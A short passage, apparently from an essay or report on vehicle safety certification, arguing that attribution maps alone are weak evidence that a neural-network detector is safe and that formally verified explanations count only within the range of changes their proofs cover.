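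On present evidence, a certifier should not accept an ordinary attribution map by itself as evidence that a detector is safe. A high score for a cue the detector should not rely on is a good reason to test, and if the test confirms the fault, it counts against the detector even if the map is generally unreliable. A low score should carry weight only if the manufacturer has measured how often the method detects reliance on that kind of cue, using networks similar to the one in the vehicle. Formally verified explanations deserve more weight, but only for the range of changes the proof covers, which would not normally include removing a zebra crossing.
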